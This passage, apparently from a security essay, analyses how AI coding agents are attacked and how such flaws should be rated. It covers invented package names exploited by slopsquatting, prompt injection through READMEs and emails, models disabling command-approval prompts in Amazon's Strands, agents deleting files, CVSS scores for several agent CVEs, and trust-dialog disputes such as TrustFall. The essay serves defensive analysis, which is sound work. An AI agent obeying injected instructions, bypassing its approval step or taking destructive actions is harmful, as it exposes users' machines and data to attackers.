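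Such accidents continue. In the autumn of 2026, SC Media UK published *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, and TechRadar published *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage.

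### Package names that a model invented

A hallucination can also give an attacker a way in. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can ask models many programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names in their answers, and publish malicious packages under those names. When a model later suggests one of these packages to someone who installs it, the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

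*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent package names. Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked every package name in the answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were of packages that didn't exist at the time. The best commercial models of 2024 did about as well. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

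The errors are useful to attackers because they recur. All five models, from four different companies, produced the same 104 made-up names, so an attacker who registered one of them could target users of several products. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale would cost an attacker about $1,160 in model fees.

So far few people seem to have exploited this. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. Churilov accidentally made one list of names public, but people registered those no faster than the names he kept private. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and someone registered another with malware after his tests.

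*Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives a much more alarming figure for models that run on a user's own computer. Its classifier flagged 179 package recommendations as hallucinated, and about half of those names already existed on PyPI as squats or low-quality lookalikes. The two results are compatible, because *Names Can Hurt* counted any existing package with suspicious details, however old, and counted repeated recommendations each time. One name, "pil", accounts for 36 of the flags. Python programmers use that name in their code to import a genuine package called Pillow, so a model could easily confuse the two. The figure is evidence that models often confuse package names, but it doesn't show that attackers have registered half of the hallucinated ones.

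Agents make the problem worse by installing packages themselves. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered the package name "react-codeshift" before an attacker did. A model had apparently invented the name by merging the names of two real packages. It first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents and spread from there, and real agents were trying to run the package although nobody had written it. An agent that checks whether a package exists before installing it would avoid most invented names, but the check fails once an attacker has registered the name.

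In these attacks, the model mistakenly picks a name under which the attacker has published code. The agent isn't hijacked in the usual sense, because the attacker needs no prompt injection and the agent is still trying to do what its user asked. But the attacker's chosen code still runs on a stranger's machine, which is remote code execution. It leaves the usual evidence: an installation in the process records, new files and often a network connection. The attacker can't choose the victim or the moment, but can wait for models to repeat the error.

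An invented name can also lead to an ordinary hijacking. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) examined what happens when a user asks a coding assistant to download a GitHub project by name but doesn't give the owner's name, which is part of the address. Models queried directly invented the owner for 92% of recently popular projects. Anyone could register some of the resulting addresses. The researchers got commercial coding assistants to download projects from such addresses, and the projects contained instructions for the agent. The 92% isn't the attack's success rate, since an assistant may catch the model's error before it downloads anything.

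### Where the flaw lies

Security researchers agree that the system is flawed if the agent obeys the README, but they disagree about which part is at fault. Their answers affect who has to fix it and when the repair is finished.

Joseph Thacker, who earns bounties by finding flaws in AI products, argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025) that injection is usually just the means of delivering an attack. He roughly estimates that in about 95% of cases, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after the injection has worked.

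Thacker's examples all concern an assistant that reads a user's email. An attacker sends a message containing instructions for the assistant, which then leaks the user's private messages. It might put them in the address of an image, which the user's browser loads automatically from the attacker's server. It might also email them to the attacker or include them in a request for a web page. The injection is much the same each time, but each leak needs a different fix. The application should not load images from untrusted addresses, should ask the user before sending an email, and should fetch only pages whose addresses the user supplied. He complains that companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, which costs researchers money and leaves flaws open.

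Thacker would call the injection itself a vulnerability in exceptional cases. Suppose a company uses a model to read security logs and raise alerts, and an intruder writes text into the logs that makes the model ignore the intrusion. The developer can't fix this by removing a dangerous tool, because the attack works through the model's judgement, which is the whole product.

In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Daniel Miessler (2025) replied to Thacker that confusing instructions with data is always a vulnerability. He argued mainly by comparison with SQL injection, which also comes from treating a user's input as commands. Nobody describes SQL injection as merely a delivery route for attacks on databases.

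Miessler also compares the application to the Pope, who must walk among crowds to do his job. Being close to thousands of strangers makes the Pope vulnerable, even if everyone accepts the risk. Miessler thinks acknowledging the vulnerability matters because people who see a danger as just part of the job stop looking for alternatives. For language models, he suggests engineers might find a way to sign genuine instructions, or to separate them from data in hardware.

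The comparison with SQL injection supports Miessler's argument less than he thinks. Programmers treat SQL injection as a flaw in the application that pasted a user's input into a query, and they fix it there, because the database runs whatever query it receives. An agent's harness does the same kind of pasting, but its developer has no equivalent of a parameterised query, as Miessler notes. He has identified a real weakness, but the agent's developer can't remove it, whereas they can change everything on Thacker's list right away. Miessler accepts part of this, agreeing that a bounty report should demonstrate an attack and its impact.

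The standard catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), is compatible with both views. It numbers types of flaw, while CVEs number individual flaws. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's ten main risks for language models to these types. Prompt injection has its own number, CWE-1427, which supports Miessler's view. But the paper also links it to older types, including command injection (CWE-77), code injection (CWE-94) and SQL injection (CWE-89), because injected text often does its damage through one of them. The paper matches excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, to missing authorisation (CWE-862) and missing authentication (CWE-306), which are the sort of flaws Thacker wants people to report.

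Singh and colleagues found no CWE type for misinformation, because it comes from how models generate text rather than from a fault in how developers built the software. CWE therefore has no entry for the false claim about Windows, but several of its entries fit the setup command.

Microsoft takes a position close to Thacker's. Its researchers attribute the two Semantic Kernel flaws to the agent's architecture and the design of its tools. They too compare agents with early websites that passed untrusted input straight into SQL queries, but they use the comparison to argue for repairing the software around the model. Microsoft wrote that software itself, so it wasn't shifting the blame. It also recommends filtering the model's input for malicious intent and monitoring the host for unusual programs.

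For the agent that summarises a project, all three views lead to much the same first step. The developer can remove the shell, or at least require approval for every command, because a summary only requires reading files. Thacker would then consider the flaw fixed. Microsoft would also monitor the machine. Miessler would still list the model's confusion as an open risk, since a tool added later may make it dangerous again.

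The choice matters more for an agent that has to run the project's tests. Its developer can't remove the shell without making the agent useless, and can only restrict the commands, confine them or ask the user about them. The remaining risk comes from the model's inability to tell whose instructions it is reading, which Miessler wants people to keep calling a vulnerability.

The README can mislead the summarising agent even if the agent has no shell. The agent can't run the attacker's command, but it can write that the library is safe and well tested, and the developer may then install it.

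## The case for rating it like any other remote code execution

An attacker who hijacks the agent can run commands of their choice, just as they could after exploiting a buffer overflow. This is true whether Thacker or Miessler is right about where the flaw lies. People who rate a hijacked agent like any other case of remote code execution therefore argue that severity depends on what the attacker gains, and that the trick used to fool the program matters only if it makes the attack easier or harder to carry out.

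Analysts already rate conventional software this way. Log4Shell scored 10 out of 10, even though the Log4j lookup feature behind it worked as designed.

Microsoft's severity scale for Windows (2021) rates a lesser flaw as remote code execution if it combines with something the software does by design to let an attacker run code. The rule is older than today's coding agents and covers only Windows, so it doesn't settle how to rate an agent. But the reasoning applies easily to agents, because an agent runs commands by design and the injection determines which ones.

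If an intruder has copied a company's keys from a developer's account, the security team has to isolate the machine and replace the keys, whether the intruder got in through a browser flaw or a line in a README. If the README attack were rated lower, the team would probably respond later, even though the intruder had the same keys.

### The base metrics

FIRST, the American non-profit that owns CVSS, defines eight base metrics in version 3.1. An analyst chooses a value for each metric, and most values correspond to a fixed number.

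| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
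| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses into something under separate security control | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The ability to run arbitrary commands normally justifies a rating of High for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is High when the attacker obtains everything in the affected component, or something whose disclosure is serious in itself, such as an administrator's password. An attacker with a shell can read any file that the account has rights to read. The same reasoning applies to integrity, which concerns changes to data.

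Availability is less obvious because it refers to whether a service keeps running, not whether its data survives. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the example of an attacker who deletes all of a website's files, which harms only integrity because the server still works. But an attacker with a shell can also stop the server, which harms availability.

Analysts may count only what the attacker gained through the flaw. A developer who gets their own agent to run a command on their own laptop gains nothing, because they could already run it, so all three impacts are None and the score is 0. A stranger who gets the same agent to run the same command had no access before, so the analyst counts the command's full impact.

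### The formula

With unchanged scope, the calculation is short:

```
Combined impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
Impact          = 6.42 × combined impact
Exploitability  = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Base score      = Impact + Exploitability
```

The analyst rounds the sum up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. If the impact is zero, the score is 0, no matter how easy the attack is.

An agent with shell access might answer the public on a company's website. A visitor can attack it over the network without an account or help from anyone at the company. Under CVSS, the combined impact is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.915, which is multiplied by 6.42 to give an impact score of 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The two add up to 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8.

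The next table varies that attack. "Click" stands for anything the victim has to do, and the attacker never needs an account.

| Attack | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, over the network, no click | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Commands, over the network, with a click | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Commands, local, with a click | 5.87 | 1.83 | 7.8 | High |
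| Commands, local, complex, with a click | 5.87 | 1.05 | 7.0 | High |
| Slightly altered output, over the network, with a click | 1.41 | 2.84 | 4.3 | Medium |

Medium begins at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. Total impact alone contributes 5.87 points. Exploitability, which reflects how the attack works, can add up to 3.89, and slightly more than one point is enough to reach High. The attack can still be rated Medium if the attacker needs an ordinary account first, since the fourth row then falls to 6.7.

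The last row is the README that tricks an agent into praising a library. It is as easy to carry out as the attack in the second row, so the 4.5-point difference comes entirely from what the attacker gains. Thacker's email assistant falls between them. If it leaks all of a user's mail but can't alter anything, only confidentiality is High, and the score is 7.5 if the attack needs no click from the user or 6.5 if it does.

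Attack complexity is hard to judge for a language model because the same injection may work once and fail the next time. FIRST reserves Low for attacks that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully. In NVIDIA's test, one agent ran the command in the PyCronos issue and Cursor refused it. An analyst could therefore reasonably choose High complexity. The network attack's score would then drop from 9.8 to 8.1 if the attack needs no click, and from 8.8 to 7.5 if it needs one. Both lower scores are still rated High, although the no-click attack loses its Critical rating.

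These scores are based on judgement, not on direct measurements of harm. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then adjusted the formula's parameters until its results roughly agreed, accepting errors of up to half a point. The attack in the fourth row scores 6.92 before rounding, so it could just as well be rated Medium. But a half-point error can't explain the gap between 8.8 and 4.3.

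### Changed scope

Semantic Kernel's two flaws scored above 9.8 even though both vectors (the strings that record an analyst's choices) require the attacker to have some privileges. The reason is scope. CVSS groups resources by the mechanism that controls access to them, such as an operating system, a database or a sandbox. When a flaw in a component under one mechanism lets an attacker harm something under another, the scope has changed, and a harsher formula applies:

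```
Impact     = 7.52 × (combined impact − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined impact − 0.02)^15
Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)
```

The number for low privileges also rises from 0.62 to 0.68. With all three impacts rated High, the impact score is 6.05. A network attack of low complexity that needs low privileges and no click has an exploitability score of 3.11. The two scores add up to 9.16, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.89, which rounds up to 9.9. With unchanged scope, the same attack would score 8.8.

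The CVE Program's official entries for both flaws have this exact vector but list the score as 10, probably because someone rounded 9.9 to a whole number. The entries are *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), for the hotel-search flaw, and *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), for the flaw in the download function. Microsoft (2026) lists the hotel-search flaw at 9.9.

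A score of 10 would be correct if the attacker needed no privileges, but Microsoft's advisory is inconsistent about that. One FAQ answer refers to "any authenticated attacker", while another describes an attacker who doesn't need to sign in. The second description fits a search box open to the public.

Changed scope is easy to defend for the download function, because the attacker's script began in a sandbox and ended up on the host, and FIRST gives a sandbox as an example of a separate authority. The hotel search is more debatable, because there the attacker's code ran with the application's own permissions. FIRST treats a malicious PDF that compromises other files on the reader's computer as unchanged scope, since the operating system controls both the PDF reader and the files. By that comparison, the hotel-search flaw should score 8.8, or 9.8 if the attacker needs no account. However,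 FIRST counts scope as changed when a web application that gives people access only to its own pages has a flaw that exposes the operating system's files. That example supports Microsoft's choice, since the hotel search is rather similar in offering the public only hotels.

Both flaws are in a framework, which partly explains their high scores. An analyst who scores a shared library can't know how every developer will use it, so FIRST tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case, including that the program containing the library has high privileges. Each product built on the library should then get its own score, which is 0 if the product never calls the faulty function. The 9.9 therefore describes an exposed hotel agent with broad rights, and many other agents built with Semantic Kernel should score lower.

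### What version 4.0 alters

FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, and three of its changes affect agents:

- A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions in the target's setup. Attack complexity now covers only the defences that an attacker has to get around.
- User interaction can be passive, as when someone views a page in the normal course of work, or active, as when someone dismisses a warning.
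- Scope is gone. Analysts rate the harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately.

Version 4.0 also replaces the sum of impact and exploitability with experts' ranking of attack types. The zero-click network attack with total impact on one system scores 9.3 instead of 9.8. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score is calculated by assuming the worst about threats and the user's environment until somebody supplies better information. Scores that use only the base metrics carry the label CVSS-B, so that readers know this information is missing.

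Hijacking an agent to run commands is still rated severe under the new version, but its finer categories give analysts more to disagree about, as the two flaws in an Amazon product discussed below show.

### Five flaws with scores from 6.5 to 9.9

All five flaws in this table let an attacker run code through an agent. The code runs immediately, except with the download function, where it runs when the user next signs in. Attack complexity is Low in every case.

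| Flaw | Attack vector | Privileges | Interaction | Scope | Impacts | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel hotel search, CVE-2026-26030 | Network | Low | None | Changed | All High | 9.9 |
| Semantic Kernel download, CVE-2026-25592 | Network | Low | None | Changed | All High | 9.9 |
| Amazon Strands shell tool, CVE-2026-18733 | Network | None | Required | Unchanged | All High | 8.8 |
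| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Local | None | Required | Unchanged | All High | 7.8 |
| MS-Agent shell tool, CVE-2026-2256 | Network | None | None | Unchanged | C and I Low, A None | 6.5 |

If severity depends on what the attacker gains, a 3.4-point spread in scores is hard to justify. Much of the spread arises because scorers interpret the same rules differently, especially those on where the attack comes from and what the victim has to do.

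### Local or network

Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In August 2025 Microsoft published an advisory titled *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), crediting Rehberger and two other researchers. It listed the attack vector as Local. "The word Remote in the title refers to the location of the attacker," Microsoft explained, whereas the attack itself takes place on the victim's machine.

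This follows FIRST's rule for infected documents. If a browser downloads a malicious document and the flaw is in a separate office program that opens it, the vector is Local, because the office program has nothing to do with the network. If the flaw is in the browser itself, the vector is Network, because the browser is what receives the malicious data.

An agent can resemble either the browser or the office program. When OpenHands loaded Rehberger's web page, it fetched the text and acted on it, as a flawed browser would. A coding agent that reads a README its user copied to disk the day before is more like the office program, though the attacker may have written the same sentence in both places. FIRST also counts an attack as Network if it needs a network connection to succeed, even if the attacker launches it locally. That rule would cover an injection that has the agent download the attacker's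 program.

In November 2025 Microsoft scored another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-64660, as a network attack. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025), an entry in a security company's database, lists it at 8.0 and says the attack requires a click and low privileges. The August flaw would have scored 8.8 if Microsoft had classified it as a network attack and changed nothing else.

People objected to the document rule before coding agents existed. *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3*, from the threat intelligence vendor Flashpoint, criticises it as one of the bigger problems with version 3, because an attack through a PDF counts as local even if the attacker has never had access to the machine. That criticism seems fair for agents too, because a metric meant to reflect how many people could attempt an attack shouldn't depend on whether the agent or its user fetched the file.

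If the attack needs no click, rating its vector as local instead of network lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.4, and the flaw drops from Critical to High. An attack that does need a click loses one point and stays High.

### What counts as user interaction

FIRST defines User Interaction as Required if a person other than the attacker, or a process that such a person started, must take part. Read literally, this covers nearly every attack on a coding agent that somebody starts by hand. The victim of PyCronos, for example, took part by asking for help with the project's open issues, without clicking on anything suspicious. But nobody else has to take part when an attacker manipulates an agent that sorts new issues on a schedule or answers visitors on a website.

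Analysts don't apply the rule consistently, even within one company. The shell tool in Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source kit for building agents, asks a person to approve each command. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division dated 3 August, explains that the model could control the setting that turned off this approval step. Text from an untrusted page could therefore lead the model to run a command without approval.

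Three weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) described nearly the same flaw in a tool that runs Python code. The model could again switch off the question, this time by passing the setting through a separate tool that bundles several calls together. Amazon fixed this by making the Python tool read the setting only from the operator's configuration.

| Flaw in Strands | Interaction | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
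|---|---|---|---|
| Shell tool | Required | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Python tool | None | 8.1 | 9.2 |

The shell flaw is worse under version 3.1, but the Python flaw is much worse under 4.0. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) gives both vectors for the shell tool. For the Python tool, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) gives the 3.1 vector, and *CVE-2026-78379 Detail* (2026) gives the 4.0 vector. The latter is from NVD, the vulnerability database of the American standards agency NIST.

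Amazon decided that the shell attack requires a user's active participation and that the Python attack requires none, but neither bulletin identifies anything a victim must do in one case and not in the other. The shell attack scored 7.5 because CVSS version 4.0 lowers the score heavily for active participation.

Under version 3.1, Amazon also rated the Python flaw's attack complexity High, possibly because the attack works only on agents that have both tools. But FIRST tells analysts to assume the vulnerable configuration, and with Low complexity the Python flaw would score 9.8. Version 4.0 records such conditions separately as attack requirements, which Amazon entered for both flaws. If both flaws were scored the same way under version 3.1, they would both get 8.8 or both get 9.8, depending on whether giving the agent its task counts as user interaction.

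In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025), NIST reviewed scores from HiddenLayer, an AI security company, and agreed with only four of the eight metrics for one flaw. It changed User Interaction from None to Required because the attack involved browsing, clicking a link or handling a file. It also lowered confidentiality and integrity to Low and availability to None. HiddenLayer's vector gives a score of 9.9, and NIST's gives 5.4. The User Interaction change alone would have lowered the score only to 9.0, so most of the difference came from the impact ratings.

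### Low impact for arbitrary commands

MS-Agent, an open-source framework from ModelScope, has the score that fits worst with the others. Its shell tool checked commands against a list of forbidden patterns, but injected text could lead the agent to request a harmful command that the list missed. *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a coordination centre sponsored by CISA, warns that an attacker could run any command with the agent's rights, and so could alter system files, steal data or move on to other machines. SecurityWeek's headline was *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise*.

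CISA scored the flaw 6.5, or Medium. GCVE's public database entry, *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026), lists CISA's vector, which rates the impact on confidentiality and integrity as Low, with no effect on availability. Red Hat lists its own AI products as affected and rates the flaw "Moderate".

FIRST's definitions don't support this. Low confidentiality means that the attacker can't choose what information they get, or that the loss is limited and not serious, but someone with a shell can choose what to take. With all three impacts rated High and the rest of CISA's vector unchanged, the score is 9.8. It would still be 8.8 if an analyst insisted that the user must first send the agent to a hostile page.

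CISA may have assumed that the agent runs from an account with few rights. That would be sensible for one careful company, but the rule for shared libraries calls for the opposite assumption. In its separate judgement of technical impact, CISA rated MS-Agent "partial" and the Semantic Kernel flaws "total". As of June, NVD still listed MS-Agent as awaiting analysis, so NIST had not corrected the score.

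On this view, a low score like this is a mistake. A company that sorts its repairs by CVSS would fix the Copilot flaw before the MS-Agent flaw, even though the latter gives an attacker a shell and CERT/CC had not obtained a patch for it when it published its notice.

### Microsoft's scale for AI

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) extended the company's severity scale to flaws specific to AI. The current version of the scale ties the severity of a prompt injection to "the resulting security impact". An injection that leads to privileged actions is rated Critical if the user doesn't have to click anything and Important if they do. This is similar to the step in CVSS from 9.8 (Critical) to 8.8 (High).

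Microsoft applies the same two grades to input perturbation, in which an attacker slightly alters valid input, such as an image, so that a model misreads it. This has little in common technically with an injected instruction, but it gets the same rating if it results in a privileged action on somebody else's behalf. Microsoft thus comes close to saying directly that severity depends on the result of an attack.

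Microsoft uses the grades more loosely in its advisories. It labelled the hotel-search flaw Important despite its score of 9.9 and a vector that requires no user interaction. The flaw would be Critical on the AI scale if Microsoft regarded it as a prompt injection, but the advisory classes it as an exposed dangerous function. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, and it judged exploitation of this flaw unlikely.

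Microsoft also rates the 7.8 and 8.0 Copilot flaws Important, along with CVE-2025-62453, which STAR Labs lists at 5.0. That flaw let an attacker bypass a security feature because Copilot didn't properly check the model's output, and it affected only integrity. Microsoft's "Important" label covers scores from 5.0 to 9.9, so it is of little use for comparing flaws, and anyone who cites it as evidence that agents' flaws are less than critical would need to check the vector too.

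### Severity and risk

A 9.9 can sound like an emergency even if nobody ever attempts the attack. FIRST states that a base score describes severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and what the victim has to lose. FIRST made the version 3.1 revisions partly because people were using base scores as if they measured risk.

Likelihood estimates look very different from the severity scores. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days.

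| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | EPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel hotel search | 9.9 | 0.1% (spring 2026) |
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | 7.8 | 12.09% (8 June 2026) |
| MS-Agent | 6.5 | 2.1% (8 November 2026) |

vuln.today's *Semantic Kernel* gives the figure for the hotel search, and CVELogic's *CVE-2025-53773* gives the one for Copilot. The figures are from different dates, and EPSS estimates can change quickly. The Copilot estimate was 6.60% eight days earlier. Even so, the flaw with the highest severity has by far the lowest estimate.

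Someone who rates hijacked agents like other remote code execution can accept all this. A buffer overflow in a program that hardly anyone uses also gets a high base score and a low probability of exploitation. Analysts don't lower the overflow's base score because an attack is unlikely, so they have no reason to lower the agent's on those grounds. The objection is a good argument against treating any base score as a measure of danger, but it applies equally to other software flaws.

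Some institutions do treat the score that way. FIRST notes that payment card industry rules require merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Under such a rule, a shop fails if an attacker can manipulate its chatbot into giving slightly wrong answers, a flaw that scores 4.3, just as it fails if its agent gives an attacker a shell.

CVSS has optional adjustments for people who need more than severity. The temporal metrics in version 3.1 lower a score if no exploit code exists, if the vendor has issued a fix or if the evidence for the flaw is weak. They reduce Microsoft's 9.9 for the hotel search to 8.6. Their effect is small by design, and setting every temporal metric to its lowest-scoring value reduces a 9.8 only to 7.8.

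The environmental metrics can change the score more, because they let an organisation replace the assumptions in the base score with facts about its own machines. Suppose a company runs the public website agent from the 9.8 example under an account that can reach almost nothing of value. A successful attacker would do only limited damage, so all three impacts are set to Low and the score is 7.3. If the agent also works only when an employee starts it, the score is 6.3, which is Medium.

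## The case that the user gave permission

A severity score only makes sense if there is a vulnerability, and companies that make coding agents sometimes reject a report by arguing that there isn't one. They accept that a stranger's code ran on the user's machine, but argue that the user had allowed it to, so nobody broke in.

The argument is older than AI agents, because programmers' tools have long run code that comes with a project. A build tool follows the project's build script, and installing a package can run code that its author wrote. NVIDIA's researchers got past Cursor this way. Code editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) can also start programs that a project's files specify, so VS Code asks whether the user trusts a folder and restricts some features if not. If the user trusts a hostile project, the editor may run hostile code, and few people would call that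 a flaw in the editor.

A coding agent's trust dialog works the same way. It is a security boundary because the vendor promises that nothing in a folder will run until the user accepts. If code runs before then, it has crossed that boundary, and the vendor must fix the flaw for everyone. Once the user accepts, the code runs with their permission.

Vendors do fix the first kind. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, describes how Claude Code used to run Git, the program that tracks a project's history, before it showed the dialog. A project's own Git settings can name a program for Git to start, so a hostile project could run an attacker's program while the user was still reading the question. Anthropic stopped running the Git command responsible, but Nizry then found that another allowed the same thing, and that some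 of Claude Code's own project settings also started programs too early. Anthropic had fixed all of this by 16 December 2025. Microsoft and JetBrains had already dealt with a very similar Git bug in their editors, under CVEs from 2021 and 2022.

These attacks would have worked even if the user had answered no, so no vendor could argue that the user had given permission. That argument also fails for the flaws in Amazon's Strands, because a model could turn off the approval prompt, and for Plugin4Shell, because users who had agreed to one version of a plugin could get another.

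### TrustFall

*TrustFall*, a report by Rony Utevsky that the security company Adversa AI published on 7 May 2026, describes an attack that uses MCP servers. Some of these servers run on the user's own machine, where the agent starts them like any other program. A project can include a file that lists its servers and the command that starts each one, so that everyone on a team gets the same tools. In a hostile project, one of the listed servers can be the attacker's program.

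According to Anthropic's current guide, an interactive Claude Code session normally requests separate approval before it uses a project's servers. But the project's settings can approve those servers in advance, and that approval takes effect once the user has trusted the folder. In that case, accepting the trust dialog lets the project's author approve the servers on the user's behalf.

A developer who downloads a malicious project, opens Claude Code and accepts the dialog therefore starts the attacker's program, which runs with the developer's own permissions. As with Plugin4Shell, the attack does not involve the model.

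Before version 2.1 of Claude Code, the trust dialog warned that the project's list of servers could run code. It offered three answers: trust everything, trust the folder but leave the servers off, or refuse. Anthropic replaced it with a more general question, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", and a statement that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The new dialog doesn't mention servers or offer to leave them off. The preselected answer is yes, so the user only has to press Enter to accept.

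Anthropic's security team declined the report. It told Utevsky that accepting the dialog means consenting to everything in the project's configuration. The team contrasted this with CVE-2025-59536, which Anthropic had fixed in October 2025. That flaw also let a project's servers start by themselves, but they started before the user had accepted the dialog, and the fix made them wait until afterward. An attacker could run the same program with the same rights in both cases. Anthropic ruled differently because in Utevsky's case the user had already accepted the dialog.

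Utevsky doesn't dispute that Anthropic may draw its boundary there, but he objects that users can't tell what they are agreeing to. He thinks a reasonable person would take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and wouldn't expect programs to start immediately and reach files outside the folder.

Users do learn from the dialog that Claude Code may execute files, and experienced programmers know that a running program isn't confined to the folder it came from, so their permission is reasonably well informed. But the word "here" suggests a limit that doesn't exist. Many people now starting to use coding agents aren't programmers, and they would have learned more from the old dialog.

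Utevsky also points to an inconsistency within Claude Code. A project's settings can request a mode in which the agent acts without asking first. Before enabling it, Claude Code shows a second warning in addition to the trust dialog, in red and with "No, exit" preselected. Yet in that mode the model would still have to issue a harmful command, whereas a hostile server starts without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of protection on one of them. That is a fair answer to the charge that TrustFall breaks a promise, but it doesn't explain why a hostile server, the more direct danger, gets a milder warning.

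CVE-2026-21852 let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker, and CVE-2026-33068 let a project's settings skip the trust dialog. Utevsky groups both with CVE-2025-59536 and TrustFall, and considers all four the same mistake of letting a stranger's project configure the agent. He wants Anthropic to review all such settings together instead of fixing each one when somebody reports it. Anthropic sorts the flaws by whether the user had a chance to say no, so its decision to fix the skipped dialog but not TrustFall is consistent.

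### What four tools tell the user

After Anthropic's refusal, Utevsky tested three other coding agents that run in a terminal. In their trust dialogs, all three preselected the option to trust the project, and they started the project's servers as soon as the user accepted. They differed in what they showed the user beforehand.

| Tool | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
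|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Utevsky concluded that he had found an industry-wide practice. "You can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention," he writes. His account therefore includes a ruling from only one of the four companies, Anthropic.

The table somewhat helps Anthropic's case, because a design is harder to call negligent when three competitors chose it too. But Google's dialog names the servers without spoiling the product, and Anthropic's earlier dialog let users refuse them. Either company could keep its boundary and still tell users more about what lies behind it.

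A list of server names might not help much, since the attacker chooses the names. Utevsky's examples include "linter", the name for a common type of tool that checks code for errors, and most developers would accept that without checking. Showing the command that starts each server would tell users more, but only if they can understand it.

### Permission that covers later changes

Unlike the developer in TrustFall, who at least chose to trust a stranger's project, the victim in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) trusted only their own.

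The maintainer of an open-source project opens it in Claude Code and accepts the dialog. Months later, a stranger proposes a bug fix. To review it, the maintainer switches to the branch (a parallel version of the project) with the stranger's changes and opens Claude Code. One change adds an MCP server, and the attacker's program starts before the maintainer types anything, even if they haven't signed in to Claude Code. Immersive Labs, a cybersecurity training company, saw no further approval prompt in its demonstration, although Anthropic's guide now describes a separate approval.

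Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". Trust in a folder extends to whatever the user later checks out into it, including other branches, as it does in VS Code. The dialog is therefore not meant to protect against a malicious branch in a trusted project, and signing in isn't a security boundary either.

Immersive Labs concedes that Anthropic is right under Anthropic's own threat model, its statement of which attacks the product should withstand. But Immersive Labs objects to the threat model itself, arguing that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it.

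This objection is stronger than Utevsky's. A clearer dialog could have warned the developer in his example, but no wording would have helped the maintainer, because the hostile file didn't exist when they answered. They had also switched to the branch to find out whether the changes were any good. VS Code's example shows that the rule is customary, but not that it suits a tool people open specifically to review strangers' code.

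Immersive Labs suggests that when the user grants trust, Claude Code should record a fingerprint of each file that can make it run a program. If one of those files later changed, Claude Code would name it and ask for trust again. The company admits that ordinary changes would also trigger the question and that some users would click through it. Someone who already had access to the machine could also alter the stored fingerprints. Even so, the maintainer would have learned, while it was still useful to know, that a stranger's branch had changed a file that starts programs.

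### Pipelines with nobody to ask

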